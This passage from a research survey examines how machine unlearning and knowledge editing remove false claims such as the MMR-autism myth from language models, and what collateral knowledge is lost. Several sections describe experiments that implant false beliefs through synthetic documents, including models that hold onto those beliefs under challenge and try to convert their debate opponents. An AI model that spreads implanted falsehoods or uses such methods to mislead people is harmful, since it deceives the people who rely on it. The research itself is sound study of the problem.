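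For RMU, the search also stayed within virology, vaccines and related topics, while for the other methods it reached unrelated subjects, such as how to catch a butterfly or tell whether a mushroom is edible. When asked how virology relates to other sciences, the RMU model produced a string of broken fragments.

LLMU did most of its damage to the model's answers on adjacent questions near the end of training. At step 600, the model still gave harmful answers to 4% of the forget set, and fewer than 1% of adjacent questions scored 1. By step 740, it gave no harmful answers, but 38.5% of adjacent questions scored 1. A developer willing to accept a few harmful answers could have stopped at step 600 and kept far more of the model's knowledge.

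Both forget sets held harmful content, so applying these results to misinformation is an inference. Similar damage is likely because the algorithms work the same way whether the text is true or false. But Ko and colleagues trained three of the methods until no harmful answers remained, a test that a model producing gibberish would pass. A developer who also required true answers would reject such a model. In RESTOR, which did use false claims, unlearning also removed some true answers.

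The definition of a knowledge hole also excludes true statements that are in the forget set, and there are many of these when the forget set contains whole documents. For the biology papers, the filter removed about nine tenths of the 1,000 adjacent questions, which Ko and colleagues say is probably because the papers contain so much harmless text. If a developer put whole anti-vaccine articles that gave the correct date of the *Lancet* study into a forget set, the model could lose that date without the loss being counted as a hole.

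### Why repairs opened new holes

Ko and colleagues tried two ways to repair the LLMU model. Ordinary training on the questions it had failed eliminated scores of 1 on the adjacent questions but brought back harmful answers on 10% of the forget set. Training it to match the original model's predictions brought them back on 90%. After each repair, a new search found more questions that the model failed.

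The second repair went back to the original model and unlearned again with a different retain set, made up of 600 questions from the search, 100 adjacent questions and 117 from TruthfulQA. They did this three times, each time with questions from a new search:

| | Adjacent questions scored 1 | Newly searched-for questions scored 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First unlearning | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| Round 1 | 8.1% | 87.1% |
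| Round 2 | 65.2% | 94.9% |
| Round 3 | 27.6% | 91.7% |

Ko and colleagues suspect that any update that erases some knowledge makes other knowledge vulnerable. The retain term penalizes changes only on the examples in the retain set, while the forget term keeps changing the model until the harmful answers are gone. The update can therefore damage knowledge that the retain set does not cover.

Some of the effect may come from the experiment's design. The retain set stayed at 817 examples, so adding the failed questions meant dropping 700 TruthfulQA questions, which left their subjects less protected. The searched-for questions also differ from row to row, and some of the "new" failures may have existed before the repair. But the adjacent questions are the same in every row, so the jump from 8% to 65% is real damage. It also reached questions in the retain set, since 105 of the 161 adjacent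 questions scored 1 and only 61 adjacent questions were outside the retain set.

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an attempt to prevent holes during unlearning, in models that process both images and text. The researchers took harmless patterns, such as a step-by-step layout or the phrase "fill A with B", from the harmful answers in the forget set and used them to write questions on innocent topics. After unlearning with RMU, response quality on these questions fell by more than 79%.

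The SPAR method identifies the strongest directions in the model's representation of each answer, which are presumed to encode general patterns of language. It subtracts these before computing the forget loss, so that training acts mainly on the specific content. It also trains the model on forget-set text with the specific words masked out. SPAR kept over 98% of the original response quality, and none of the test's attempts to get harmful answers succeeded.

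This is a much better result than repairing the damage afterwards, but the test used the same kind of pattern that SPAR was built to protect. For the MMR claim, it suggests that a model could keep its ability to write about side effects, though it doesn't show that the model would keep its facts about measles.

### Facts that follow from other facts

A model can forget a fact and still be able to work it out. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of an invented family in which Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. A model that has forgotten this may still know that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. They call a fact *k* deeply unlearned if it no longer follows from what is left:

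$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\, R)$$

*K* is the set of facts stored in the model before unlearning, and *U* is the set that unlearning removed. *R* is a list of rules about families, and Ω is everything that follows from a set of facts under those rules. Deeply unlearning Wyatt's parentage requires removing that fact and at least one of the other two.

The researchers created 100 fictitious people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, trained four models on them, and tried to remove one relationship at a time. Removing a single relationship could require removing more than ten facts. The researchers measured recall, the share of a minimal set of these necessary facts that a method removed, and accuracy, the share of all other facts that it kept. No method got both above 0.8 on any model.

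Most of the lost knowledge was about other family relationships. When gradient ascent reached the required recall on the two Llama models, they retained about 60% of the remaining relationships, compared with over 80% of the biographical facts. A retain set might have reduced the damage, but none of the methods tested used one.

Wu and colleagues had in mind private and copyrighted information, which is usually true. False claims are different because true premises can't logically imply a false conclusion. If a model can validly deduce that the MMR vaccine causes autism, at least one of the premises it uses must be false. In principle, then, a developer can block every valid deduction of a false claim without removing anything true.

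Models also make invalid inferences. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a model forgets that Mount Fuji is a volcano but infers it from the crater at the summit and the premise that volcanic activity forms craters. The conclusion is right, but the inference is invalid because meteorites also form craters. A model could similarly wrongly infer that the MMR vaccine causes autism from the fact that parents often notice signs of autism soon after a child's first dose. Deep unlearning would remove that fact to prevent the inference. A better remedy would keep the fact and teach the model that the timing is a coincidence.

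Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, measured what it costs to remove all the supporting facts. They chose 100 facts about the Harry Potter novels that a model could deduce in many ways, and searched the model for chains of facts leading to each. They then compared three forget sets. One held only the target facts, another added every supporting fact from the search, and the last added a "minimum cut". This is the cheapest set of supporting facts that breaks every chain the search found, where the cost of removing a fact is the model's confidence in it. The results for NPO with a retain term on Gemma4-31B were:

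| Forget set | How far the chains were weakened (0 to 1) | Nearby answers unchanged | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 0.39 | 93% | 76% |
| All supporting facts | 1.00 | 20% | 75% |
| Minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% | 76% |

The minimum cut avoided most of the damage but left many chains usable. With plain gradient ascent, removing all the supporting facts changed every nearby answer, yet MMLU again barely reflected the damage, falling from 76% to 74%. Guessing among the five options would have matched some of the original answers, so the model had probably stopped answering that kind of question properly.

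A minimum cut tends to remove the facts with the lowest model confidence, whether or not they are true. For a false claim, a developer could give every true fact a weight so high that the cut would contain only false ones. Someone would first have to label each fact in the chains as true or false, and chains that reach the claim by a bad inference from true facts alone would remain.

### Two kinds of ripple effect

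Wang and colleagues trace a claim back to the facts that support it, whereas most research on knowledge editing studies the claim's consequences. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use the term "ripple effects" for the further changes that an edit implies. If a developer changes Lionel Messi's team in a model from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the model's answers about his league and country of residence should also change.

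The benchmark has six kinds of question. Four test whether an edit spreads to its logical consequences, facts about the new answer, facts about other people connected with the subject, and the subject's other names. The other two test whether it spreads too far. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should still name his existing sister and his mother.

Cohen and colleagues tested only edits that the models had learned, and only questions that the models had answered correctly before editing. Even so, methods that change the weights had an average accuracy between 38% and 66%. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

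The logical consequences of an edit were especially hard to get right for well-known subjects. After a method called ROME edited the model GPT-J, the model's accuracy on these consequences was 54% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Popular subjects have more connected facts, so the false claims developers most want to remove may also have the consequences that are hardest to correct.

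*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) confusingly uses the same term for unwanted damage to other facts, which editing methods should eliminate. A test that counts every changed answer as damage, as Wang and colleagues' measure of nearby knowledge does, cannot distinguish damage from correction. *RippleBench* (2025) is a better starting point for false claims. It generates questions at increasing distances from a topic and can measure how accuracy changes with distance. If unlearning the MMR claim also corrected a false belief about vaccine schedules, accuracy would rise, but the correction would lower a count of unchanged answers.

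### What should change along with the claim

Philosophers have long studied which other beliefs a person should give up along with a false one. The best-known theory, called AGM after the initials of its three creators, distinguishes contraction from revision. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) describes contraction as removing a belief, and others if necessary, so that the remaining beliefs no longer imply it. Revision adds a new belief and keeps the set consistent. Unlearning resembles contraction, and knowledge editing resembles revision. Contracting "the MMR vaccine causes autism" leaves no opinion on whether it does, which is different from believing that the vaccine is safe.

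Suppose a model holds the claim along with four other beliefs:

| Belief | Relation to the claim | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| The 1998 study proved that the vaccine causes autism (false) | Implies it | Remove |
| Parents often notice signs of autism soon after the first dose (true) | Seems to support it | Keep |
| Delaying the vaccine lowers a child's risk of autism (false) | Depends on it | Remove |
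| Some children should not have the vaccine (true) | Seems to follow from it, but has other support | Keep |

Unlearning has to remove the first belief because the claim follows from it. The last belief stays because the vaccine contains weakened live viruses, which can be dangerous for children with severe immune problems.

One can put rough numbers on the last two. If *C* is the claim and *B* is another belief, then

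$$P(B) = P(B\mid C)\,P(C) + P(B\mid \text{not } C)\,\big(1-P(C)\big)$$

Suppose unlearning lowers *P*(*C*) from 0.60 to 0.01 and leaves the links between beliefs unchanged. If the belief about delaying the vaccine has a probability of 0.90 when the claim is true and 0.02 when it is false, its overall probability should fall from 0.55 to 0.03. If the belief that some children should not have the vaccine has probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95 in the same two cases, its overall probability should fall only from 0.97 to 0.95.

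A KL retain term on text about vaccine schedules would work against the first of these changes, because it keeps the model close to its original predictions. Whoever builds the retain set therefore needs to check it for consequences of the false claim as well as the claim itself.

The example is easier than most because its conditional probabilities are simple and made up. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve open problems with treating edits as rational belief revision. One is that even experts may disagree about how strongly one fact supports another. Another is that "not X" usually leaves many possibilities open. If we learned that the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, we still wouldn't know where they lived instead. Likewise, a model can't infer what causes autism from the fact that the vaccine doesn't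 cause it.

Hase and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on sentences about a hypothetical world where some facts make others more likely, so that they could calculate exactly what a rational reasoner would conclude after each edit to a fact. In one case, they changed where a person named Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new university but didn't infer the new occupation. Across all the edits that should have changed a related answer, the model got that answer right only 1% of the time. A larger model might do better, and these edits added facts instead of removing them, but the result suggests that false consequences can easily remain after the claim they came from is removed.

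Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, found the opposite mistake when they withdrew evidence in a conversation. In their simplest task, a model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if none had it, the one with the highest score. The researchers first said that one candidate had priority, and every model chose correctly. They then withdrew that statement. If the same candidate also had the highest score, the answer should have stayed the same, but ten open models averaged only 46.7% correct. When the answer should have changed, they averaged 93.1%.

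When the models could reason briefly, the lower figure rose to 74.5%, while telling them to review the remaining evidence helped only a little. Fine-tuning on similar cases helped much more, though mainly within the same type of task. These tests withdrew the evidence in the prompt and left the models' weights unchanged, so unlearned models may behave differently. But if a model made the same mistake after unlearning the MMR claim, it would say that every child can safely have the vaccine, which could harm a child with a weakened immune system.

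## Knowing about a false claim without asserting it

People will still ask about a false claim after a developer has removed it from a model. A parent may want to know why doctors reject the idea that the MMR vaccine causes autism, and a student may want to know where the idea came from. A good answer to either question has to mention the claim. The developer therefore needs to know how unlearning affects a model's ability to discuss a claim without asserting it.

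### Use, mention and assertion

Philosophers distinguish between using an expression and mentioning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) gives two examples: "Jim went to Paris" uses the name to talk about a man, while "'Jim' has three letters" mentions the name to talk about a word. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to misinformation. Someone who calls a COVID vaccine "an experimental gene therapy" uses the phrase, but someone who repeats it to say that it is inaccurate only mentions it.

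For whole claims, assertion is the more exact notion. Geach (1965) points out in *Assertion* that a proposition can occur asserted or unasserted without changing its content. "The MMR vaccine causes autism" is normally an assertion when it stands alone. "If the MMR vaccine causes autism, autism should be more common in vaccinated children" contains the same proposition but doesn't assert it. Whether a model holds a false claim, in the sense used so far, depends only on how often its answers assert the claim, so a model can write the words often without holding the claim.

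The difference matters in four kinds of request:

| Request | What a good answer does | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| State as a fact that the MMR vaccine causes autism | Declines, or states the truth | Knowledge that the claim is false |
| Who believes that it does? | Attributes the claim to people | The history of the claim |
| Why is that wrong? | Denies the claim and gives reasons | Evidence against it |
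| "My son stopped talking a month after his MMR jab. Should his sister skip hers?" | Recognises the claim behind the question | A link from the message to the claim |

Only the first request requires the model to assert the claim. Unlearning should stop the model from complying with that request but leave it able to answer the other three.

The second request is harder to grade than it looks, because a sentence that attributes a belief can also assert it. Geach's examples are about a man whose wife may be unfaithful, but the same distinctions apply to claims about vaccines. "Some parents think that the vaccine causes autism" reports the belief without asserting or denying it. "Some parents are aware of the fact that the vaccine causes autism" also asserts the claim, and "Some parents are under the illusion that the vaccine causes autism" asserts that the claim is false. A test that searched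 answers for the words "the vaccine causes autism" would count all three as failures, although only the second asserts the false claim.

### The argument against removal

These distinctions lead to an objection to unlearning false claims at all:

1. A model cannot rebut a claim without representing it.
2. Unlearning weakens the model's representation of the claim.
3. So unlearning weakens the model's ability to rebut it.

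Geach's account of negation supports premise 1. In his view, to reject a proposition is to assert its negation, which contains the proposition. A model that could not represent "the MMR vaccine causes autism" therefore could not represent "the MMR vaccine does not cause autism" either.

But a model can represent a claim either because the claim shaped its weights during training or because the claim is in the user's message. Unlearning changes only the weights. If the message is enough for the model to rebut the claim, the conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises.

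### What the model contributes to a rebuttal

Experiments on conspiracy theories give some idea of how much a rebuttal depends on stored knowledge. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 conspiracy believers discuss their theories with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and the rest misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

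That study did not separate the effect of the model's evidence from the effects of its manner or apparent neutrality. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) separated them by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and a model condensed this into a single statement. Participants rated their confidence in the statement from 0 to 100, talked to GPT-4, and rated it again.

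| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly reduced the effect. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so the other features may still have small effects. In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single message, and 1.4 after a conversation on an unrelated subject such as cats and dogs.

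In all the conspiracy conversations, the participant supplied the claim and the model argued against it. When instructed to withhold evidence, the model still told people that their theory was false, but this achieved only about a third of the standard effect. So a model could lose most of its power to rebut a claim while still knowing what the claim is and that it is false. The main danger of unlearning is therefore losing true knowledge close to the claim. This comparison is indirect, because the model was withholding evidence it still had.

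Much of that true knowledge comes from texts that also mention the claim. Researchers compared autism rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated children largely because of the scare, so reports of their results usually mention the claim. A developer who puts every document that discusses the claim into the forget set will also put in the best evidence against it.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models can argue people into conspiracy beliefs as well as out of them. Knowing a theory's supposed evidence helps a model answer a believer, but it could also help the model convince someone new, which is a reason to remove some of that knowledge.

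### Rebutting a claim that the model never learned

A claim only a week old can be used to test more directly whether the user can supply it, because no model has had time to learn it in training. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran conversations 3 to 11 days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, and 6 to 8 days after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They used Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for the first event and 2.5 for the second. Any information either model used about the event had to come from outside its weights.

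The conversations reduced people's belief in their own theory by about 7 points after each event, compared with conversations about cats and dogs. They also reduced belief more than a fact-checked list of 15 pieces of information did, by 5.6 points for Trump and 6.5 for Kirk. A model can therefore argue against a claim it has never learned. The 7-point effect was about half the 13-point effect of the full conversation, relative to its control, in the second experiment of *Just the Facts*. But the experiments used different models and different theories, and people may give up a week-old belief more easily than one they have held for years.

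The model's approach changed when there was little evidence to use. Almost nothing was publicly known about the man who shot at Trump. In conversations about the shooting, the share of the model's sentences that used facts or reasoning was 9.7 percentage points lower than in conversations about classic conspiracy theories, and the share that stressed how much was still unknown was 7.2 points higher. A model that had unlearned both a claim and the evidence about it might also use fewer facts and stress uncertainty. That would be reasonable a week after a shooting, but telling a parent that the facts about the MMR vaccine are still unclear would make a settled question sound open.

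In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model wrongly told people he had not been murdered. Its training predated the killing, and it seems to have treated an unfamiliar true statement as false. A model that has unlearned a false claim could make the same mistake about the claim's history, for instance by denying that *The Lancet* published a study linking the vaccine to autism.

The user's message also helps only if it contains the claim. In the fourth request above, the parent never says that the vaccine causes autism, so the model has to infer the claim from the timing of the jab and the question about the sister. If unlearning has removed the association between the vaccine and autism, the model may give general advice on speech delay without addressing the parent's worry. Premise 1 is strongest in such cases, because the model can connect the message with the claim only through its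 weights.

### When a retrieved page supplies the claim

A chatbot with search can also get the claim from a web page. If that page is a good fact-check, it also supplies the rebuttal. Retrieving true claims helped in a similar way in the 2024 climate experiment. But a search can also return the false source, as it probably did with bixonimania, and then the model needs some other basis for discounting the page.

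Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, studied how a model treats a false statement presented to it as fact. They put the statement inside a tag marked "facts" in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to a model. In one test with Qwen3-8B and 80 false facts, the model acted as if the fact were true in 30% of its responses, but it did so without naming the prompt as the source in only 8% of them. It usually either disregarded the false fact or attributed it to the prompt, which is close to mentioning the claim without asserting it.

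That behaviour depends on training. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned the model on documents about thousands of false facts, placing each fact in the tag before its document. They tested the model on false facts it had not seen in training. On simple questions, the share of responses that presented the tagged fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% to 86%. The belief was still fairly shallow, as the model gave it up when challenged more often than models trained on documents about a single false fact did.

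Events dated after the model's training were an exception, since even the fine-tuned models often attributed these to the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger explain this by the models' lack of earlier knowledge of the events. A model that had unlearned a claim might similarly attribute it to the page where it appears, without asserting it. That would be better than repeating the claim as fact, but the user would still not learn that it is false.

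### Whether unlearning has to weaken the representation

Whether premise 2 holds depends on the unlearning method. An objective such as gradient ascent changes the probability of words without distinguishing between asserting a claim and mentioning it. If it makes "causes autism" less likely after "the MMR vaccine", it will probably also make those words less likely after "Doctors reject the idea that the MMR vaccine", because the model uses many of the same weights for both.

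The climate experiment comes closest to testing this. Llama-3 rarely contradicted the false claims after gradient ascent, but after gradient difference it contradicted them as often as the original model did. So unlearning can badly damage a model's ability to deny a claim, but does not always do so. The experiment did not separately score explanations of why a claim is wrong, which are harder to give than a contradiction.

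Some methods hardly weaken the representation. In the experiments on scientific claims, gradient difference often lowered scores on the training questions but barely changed scores on reworded ones. A model unlearned in this way can probably still rebut the claim, but it may also still assert it in other words. Premise 2 therefore tends to be false when the method has not removed the claim.

A developer could try to separate the two by putting assertions of the claim in the forget set, and attributions and rebuttals of it in the retain set. Examples in the two sets would share most of their words, so the model would have to learn from the surrounding text which ones to make less likely. To check the result, the developer could give the model all four requests before and after unlearning. Assertions of the claim should become rare, and answers to the other three requests should stay as good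 as before.

### Keeping the claim and labelling it false

A developer could label the claim as false in the training data instead of removing it. A human reader would learn from the label that the claim exists and is wrong, but *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that models often learn something else.

In their main experiments, the researchers implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. One false fact was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Others ranged from plausible claims about recent events to "egregious" falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

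In another experiment, they put a warning at the top of every document. A short version said that the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were false. Both warnings reduced belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. A more conspicuous warning, which described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did not help either.

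The model could understand the warnings. When the researchers asked it directly whether the documents were trustworthy, it readily identified them as false, but it didn't apply this understanding during training.

Geach's remarks on written language suggest a reason. He observes that readers of non-fiction presume that a sentence standing by itself between full stops is an assertion, unless something indicates otherwise. A warning at the top of a page does this for a human reader. Training, however, adjusts the weights to make every sentence below the warning more likely, and those sentences state the claim as fact. When a user later asks about cakes, the conversation contains no warning, but the changes to the weights remain.

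One kind of label did work: a system prompt that listed the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations with this prompt, and once they removed it, the model no longer treated the facts as true. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction was only partly effective when it was placed at the top of documents instead of in conversations.

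Sutradhar and Roger found another case in which the effect of training stayed tied to a label. They trained a model on documents preceded by a tag containing the false fact. At the lowest of three learning rates, which set the size of each training step, the model treated the fact as true only when the tag was present. At the two higher rates, it did so without the tag as well. Labels can therefore confine a falsehood to a context, but whether they do depends on training settings unrelated to the label's content.

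Many fact-checks reproduce a false post in full and add a verdict above or below it. A model trained on many of these could learn the false claims despite the verdicts. It should be safer to correct the claim in every sentence that mentions it, as in "Autism is no more common in children who have had the MMR vaccine", and to leave out long passages written from the believer's point of view. This is an inference from Slocum and colleagues' results, because their documents argued for the false fact throughout, while real fact-checks mostly argue against it.

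### How deeply a model holds an implanted falsehood

A label's failure would matter less if the model dropped the claim as soon as someone challenged it. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured what they call belief depth. A deep belief affects answers to related questions, survives challenges, and resembles genuine knowledge in the model's internal representations. "Belief" here refers to the model's behavior and activations, and implies nothing about consciousness.

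Beliefs implanted through documents often affected other tasks and held up when challenged. A model trained on the cake documents used 450°F when it wrote code for a smart oven. Telling models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense lowered belief only slightly. When a second model pointed out contradictions and tried to change their minds in a four-turn debate, the trained models mostly kept their position, and some tried to convert their opponent.

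Asking Qwen3-32B to think longer before answering left its belief almost unchanged, and the model changed its position during its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. In one example, it noted that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

The egregious facts were more fragile. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. Simple statistical classifiers trained on the models' activations could also tell most implanted falsehoods from true facts, but they failed on the most plausible falsehoods, including every implanted event dated after the model's original training.

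These results strengthen the case for removing plausible falsehoods, because neither a warning in the data nor a challenge in conversation reliably stops the model from asserting them. However, Slocum and colleagues implanted each fact with millions of words of consistent text. A claim that a model learned from the web competes with contrary evidence, so the model may stop asserting it more easily.

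### Labelling the source

Developers could instead label a document with its source, such as an anonymous blog or a medical journal, without judging whether its claims are true. These labels would be enough if models learned less from unreliable sources. Earlier research had suggested that models can learn to give more weight to documents that look reliable.

Slocum and colleagues found little sign of this. They wrote three versions of their documents, attributing the false facts to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to none. All three implanted the facts about equally well. Replacing technical terms with everyday language did weaken belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Agreement among the documents and a clear statement of the fact mattered much more. A coordinated campaign can easily meet both conditions, and its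 articles don't need reputable authors.

### Filtering before training

If labels are unreliable, a developer can filter out false documents before training the next model. The filter has to distinguish documents that assert a false claim from those that rebut it, even though both contain the claim. Gligorić and colleagues tested this on pairs of social media posts, each a piece of misinformation and a reply correcting it.

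The table applies the error rates of three classifiers to an imaginary collection of 1,000 false posts and 1,000 corrections:

| Classifier | False posts left after filtering | Corrections left after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80 | 898 |
| GPT-3.5 | 139 | 779 |
| RoBERTa fake-news detector | 51 | 21 |

The RoBERTa detector, a much smaller model, caught the most misinformation. But it removed nearly all the corrections, so false posts would outnumber corrections by more than two to one in the filtered collection, compared with equal numbers before filtering. It was the worst of the three filters, but a developer who compared them only by how much misinformation they caught would choose it.

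Confusing use with mention accounted for some of the errors. Among replies correcting misinformation or hate speech, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of those where it had misjudged whether the harmful words were used or mentioned, and 5% of those where it had judged this correctly. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones very likely do better. But a training collection can contain trillions of tokens, so developers have a strong reason to filter it with a small model that is cheap to run.

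Even with a perfect filter, a developer would have to decide whether to keep the corrections. A model trained on the corrections alone would see the claim mainly as something being denied, which is close to the training that the rebuttal argument supports. A model trained on neither the claim nor its corrections would not know about the claim, and would have little protection if it were later trained on it. The facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted most successfully included events the model had never read about, so nothing in its earlier training contradicted the false version. With a medical claim, the model would at least have related knowledge that could count against it, but a developer who expects the claim to appear in future training data has good reason to keep the corrections.

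## What makes a claim misinformation

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers wrote the falsehoods themselves, so they never had to argue about which claims were false. A developer who builds a forget set from web text does have to decide, and researchers define misinformation in different ways. Søe (2018), in *Algorithmic detection of misinformation and disinformation*, compared four projects for detecting misinformation automatically and found four definitions. One defines misinformation as something untrue that people spread unwittingly, and another as false information, "especially that which is deliberately intended to deceive", so the two projects could give opposite labels to the same post.

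### Four definitions

The simplest definition of misinformation is false information. Hoaxy, a platform for tracking online rumours and one of Søe's four projects, uses "false or inaccurate information". Altay, Berriche and colleagues point out in *A survey of expert views on misinformation* (2023) that most experiments use this definition in practice, because they test people on news that fact-checkers have rated false. The definition includes the claim that COVID vaccines contain microchips and excludes everything accurate.

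The usual counterexample to defining misinformation as false claims is a newspaper headline. In January 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* republished a story whose headline accurately reported that a "healthy" doctor had died two weeks after his COVID vaccination and that the CDC, the US public health agency, was investigating. More than 54 million people in the US saw the story on Facebook, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A Field's Dilemmas* (2024), and many of them probably concluded that the vaccine had killed him. The article made clear that the authorities had not established a link.

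Cases like this have led many researchers to count true but misleading content as misinformation. *Defining Misinformation*, by Roozenbeek and van der Linden, defines it as "information that is false or misleading, irrespective of intention or source". *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, has almost the same definition and gives the *Tribune* headline as a good example. Both papers use signs of manipulation to identify misinformation. In *Defining Misinformation*, these signs include missing context and logical fallacies. Søe goes further and argues that misleadingness, more than falsity, separates misinformation from information.

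This definition can include too much. The Cato Institute's *Misleading Panic over Misinformation* lists statements that people have called or could call misleading, including a person's warning that they had a bad reaction to the vaccine. The warning may be true and worth passing on to a friend. But it doesn't mention how rare such reactions are, and missing context of that kind was the main fault of the *Tribune* headline. Roozenbeek and van der Linden admit they have no comprehensive definition of "misleading".

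Other researchers define misinformation by the state of the evidence. *Defining and Measuring Scientific Misinformation* (Southwell, Brennen and colleagues, 2022) starts from Vraga and Bode's earlier definition of misinformation as information "considered incorrect based on the best available evidence from relevant ..." at the time. Its own definition, for science, also requires that the content contradict people or institutions that follow scientific principles and that it not add accurate evidence. The last condition excludes a scientist's sound data that contradict the prevailing view. People can apply this definition without knowing the absolute truth, but it is unclear how to apply it where experts have not reached a view. A committee of the US National Academies began with a similar definition, information that counters the scientific consensus. Its chair acknowledged that this did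 not settle when a consensus exists or when people may legitimately dissent from it.

Official advice on masks is a counterexample. In February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans to stop buying masks because they were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public (CBS News, *US Surgeon General Wants Americans To Stop Buying Face Masks*). Adams later wrote that he had been "well-intentioned but wrong on masking" and had relied on recommendations from the CDC and the World Health Organization. If those recommendations represented the best available evidence, his advice was not misinformation, but a blogger who insisted without new data that masks worked would have been spreading misinformation, despite being closer to the truth.

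Lawmakers often add a requirement of harm, which gives them a reason to intervene. An Australian bill, as Quillette (2024) quotes it, covered content "reasonably verifiable as false, misleading or deceptive" and "reasonably likely to cause or contribute to serious harm". A strict definition would require content to be both false and harmful, which would leave out harmless mistakes such as a wrong date for a party.

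Harm is often harder to establish than falsity. By May 2020 some 800 people in Iran had died of methanol poisoning, and the World Health Organization blamed rumours that alcohol protects against COVID. According to the Pulitzer Center, later research suggested that most of the people poisoned had been drinking bootleg alcohol for pleasure or escape. The rumour was false regardless, but under a definition that requires harm, whether it counted as misinformation would depend partly on research into why people drank. Southwell and colleagues leave harm out of their definition, arguing that a false tweet about vaccines is misinformation even if nobody reads it.

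### Intent and disinformation

Disinformation usually means misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive, so the same words can be either one. If someone makes up a story about a vaccine death, it is disinformation when they spread it and misinformation when a worried parent believes it and repeats it.

Intent is often hard to prove. In 2017 a project called Hamilton 68 claimed to have found more than 600 Twitter accounts with links to Russian influence operations. According to the Cato Institute, Twitter's staff looked at the accounts and concluded that they were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". People can also tell a deliberate lie without bad intent. Early in the Russian invasion of 2022, Ukrainians celebrated the "Ghost of Kyiv", a pilot who had supposedly shot down six Russian planes in one night. Ukraine's air force later admitted that the pilot was a myth. Roozenbeek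 and van der Linden call the story a deliberate lie with arguably defensible motives, and note that people who don't support Ukraine would be less likely to find those motives defensible.

In *Knowledge and Disinformation* (2023), the philosopher Mona Simion rejects the usual definition more thoroughly, arguing that disinformation need not be false or intended to mislead. Her main example is a trusted village journalist who is too easily impressed by scientific disagreement and reports on local television that scientists disagree about climate change and the safety of vaccines. The report is true, since a few isolated scientists do dissent, and the journalist doesn't mean to mislead anyone. But her viewers now hesitate when they hear experts say that vaccines are safe. Simion calls this a classic case of disinformation and concludes that any definition that excludes it is wrong.

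On her account, disinformation is content that tends to create or increase ignorance in its context. She also gives a more exact version for a particular audience. A message *r* carries disinformation about a proposition *p* if

$$p \text{ is true} \quad\text{and}\quad P(p \mid r) < P(p)$$

*P* is the probability of *p* given the evidence available to the audience. Suppose the villagers' evidence makes it 95% likely that vaccines are safe, and the broadcast lowers this to 80%. If vaccines are safe, the broadcast carries disinformation, even though every sentence in it is true.

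Simion considers the objection that this definition includes far too much. Suppose someone says that it is raining, and the listener knows that Mary dislikes rain. The remark gives the listener reason to think Mary is less likely to be out for a walk. If she is out for a walk, the remark counts as disinformation. Simion accepts this result, replying that people can disinform without being to blame, and that the accusation sounds odd only because nobody was discussing Mary.

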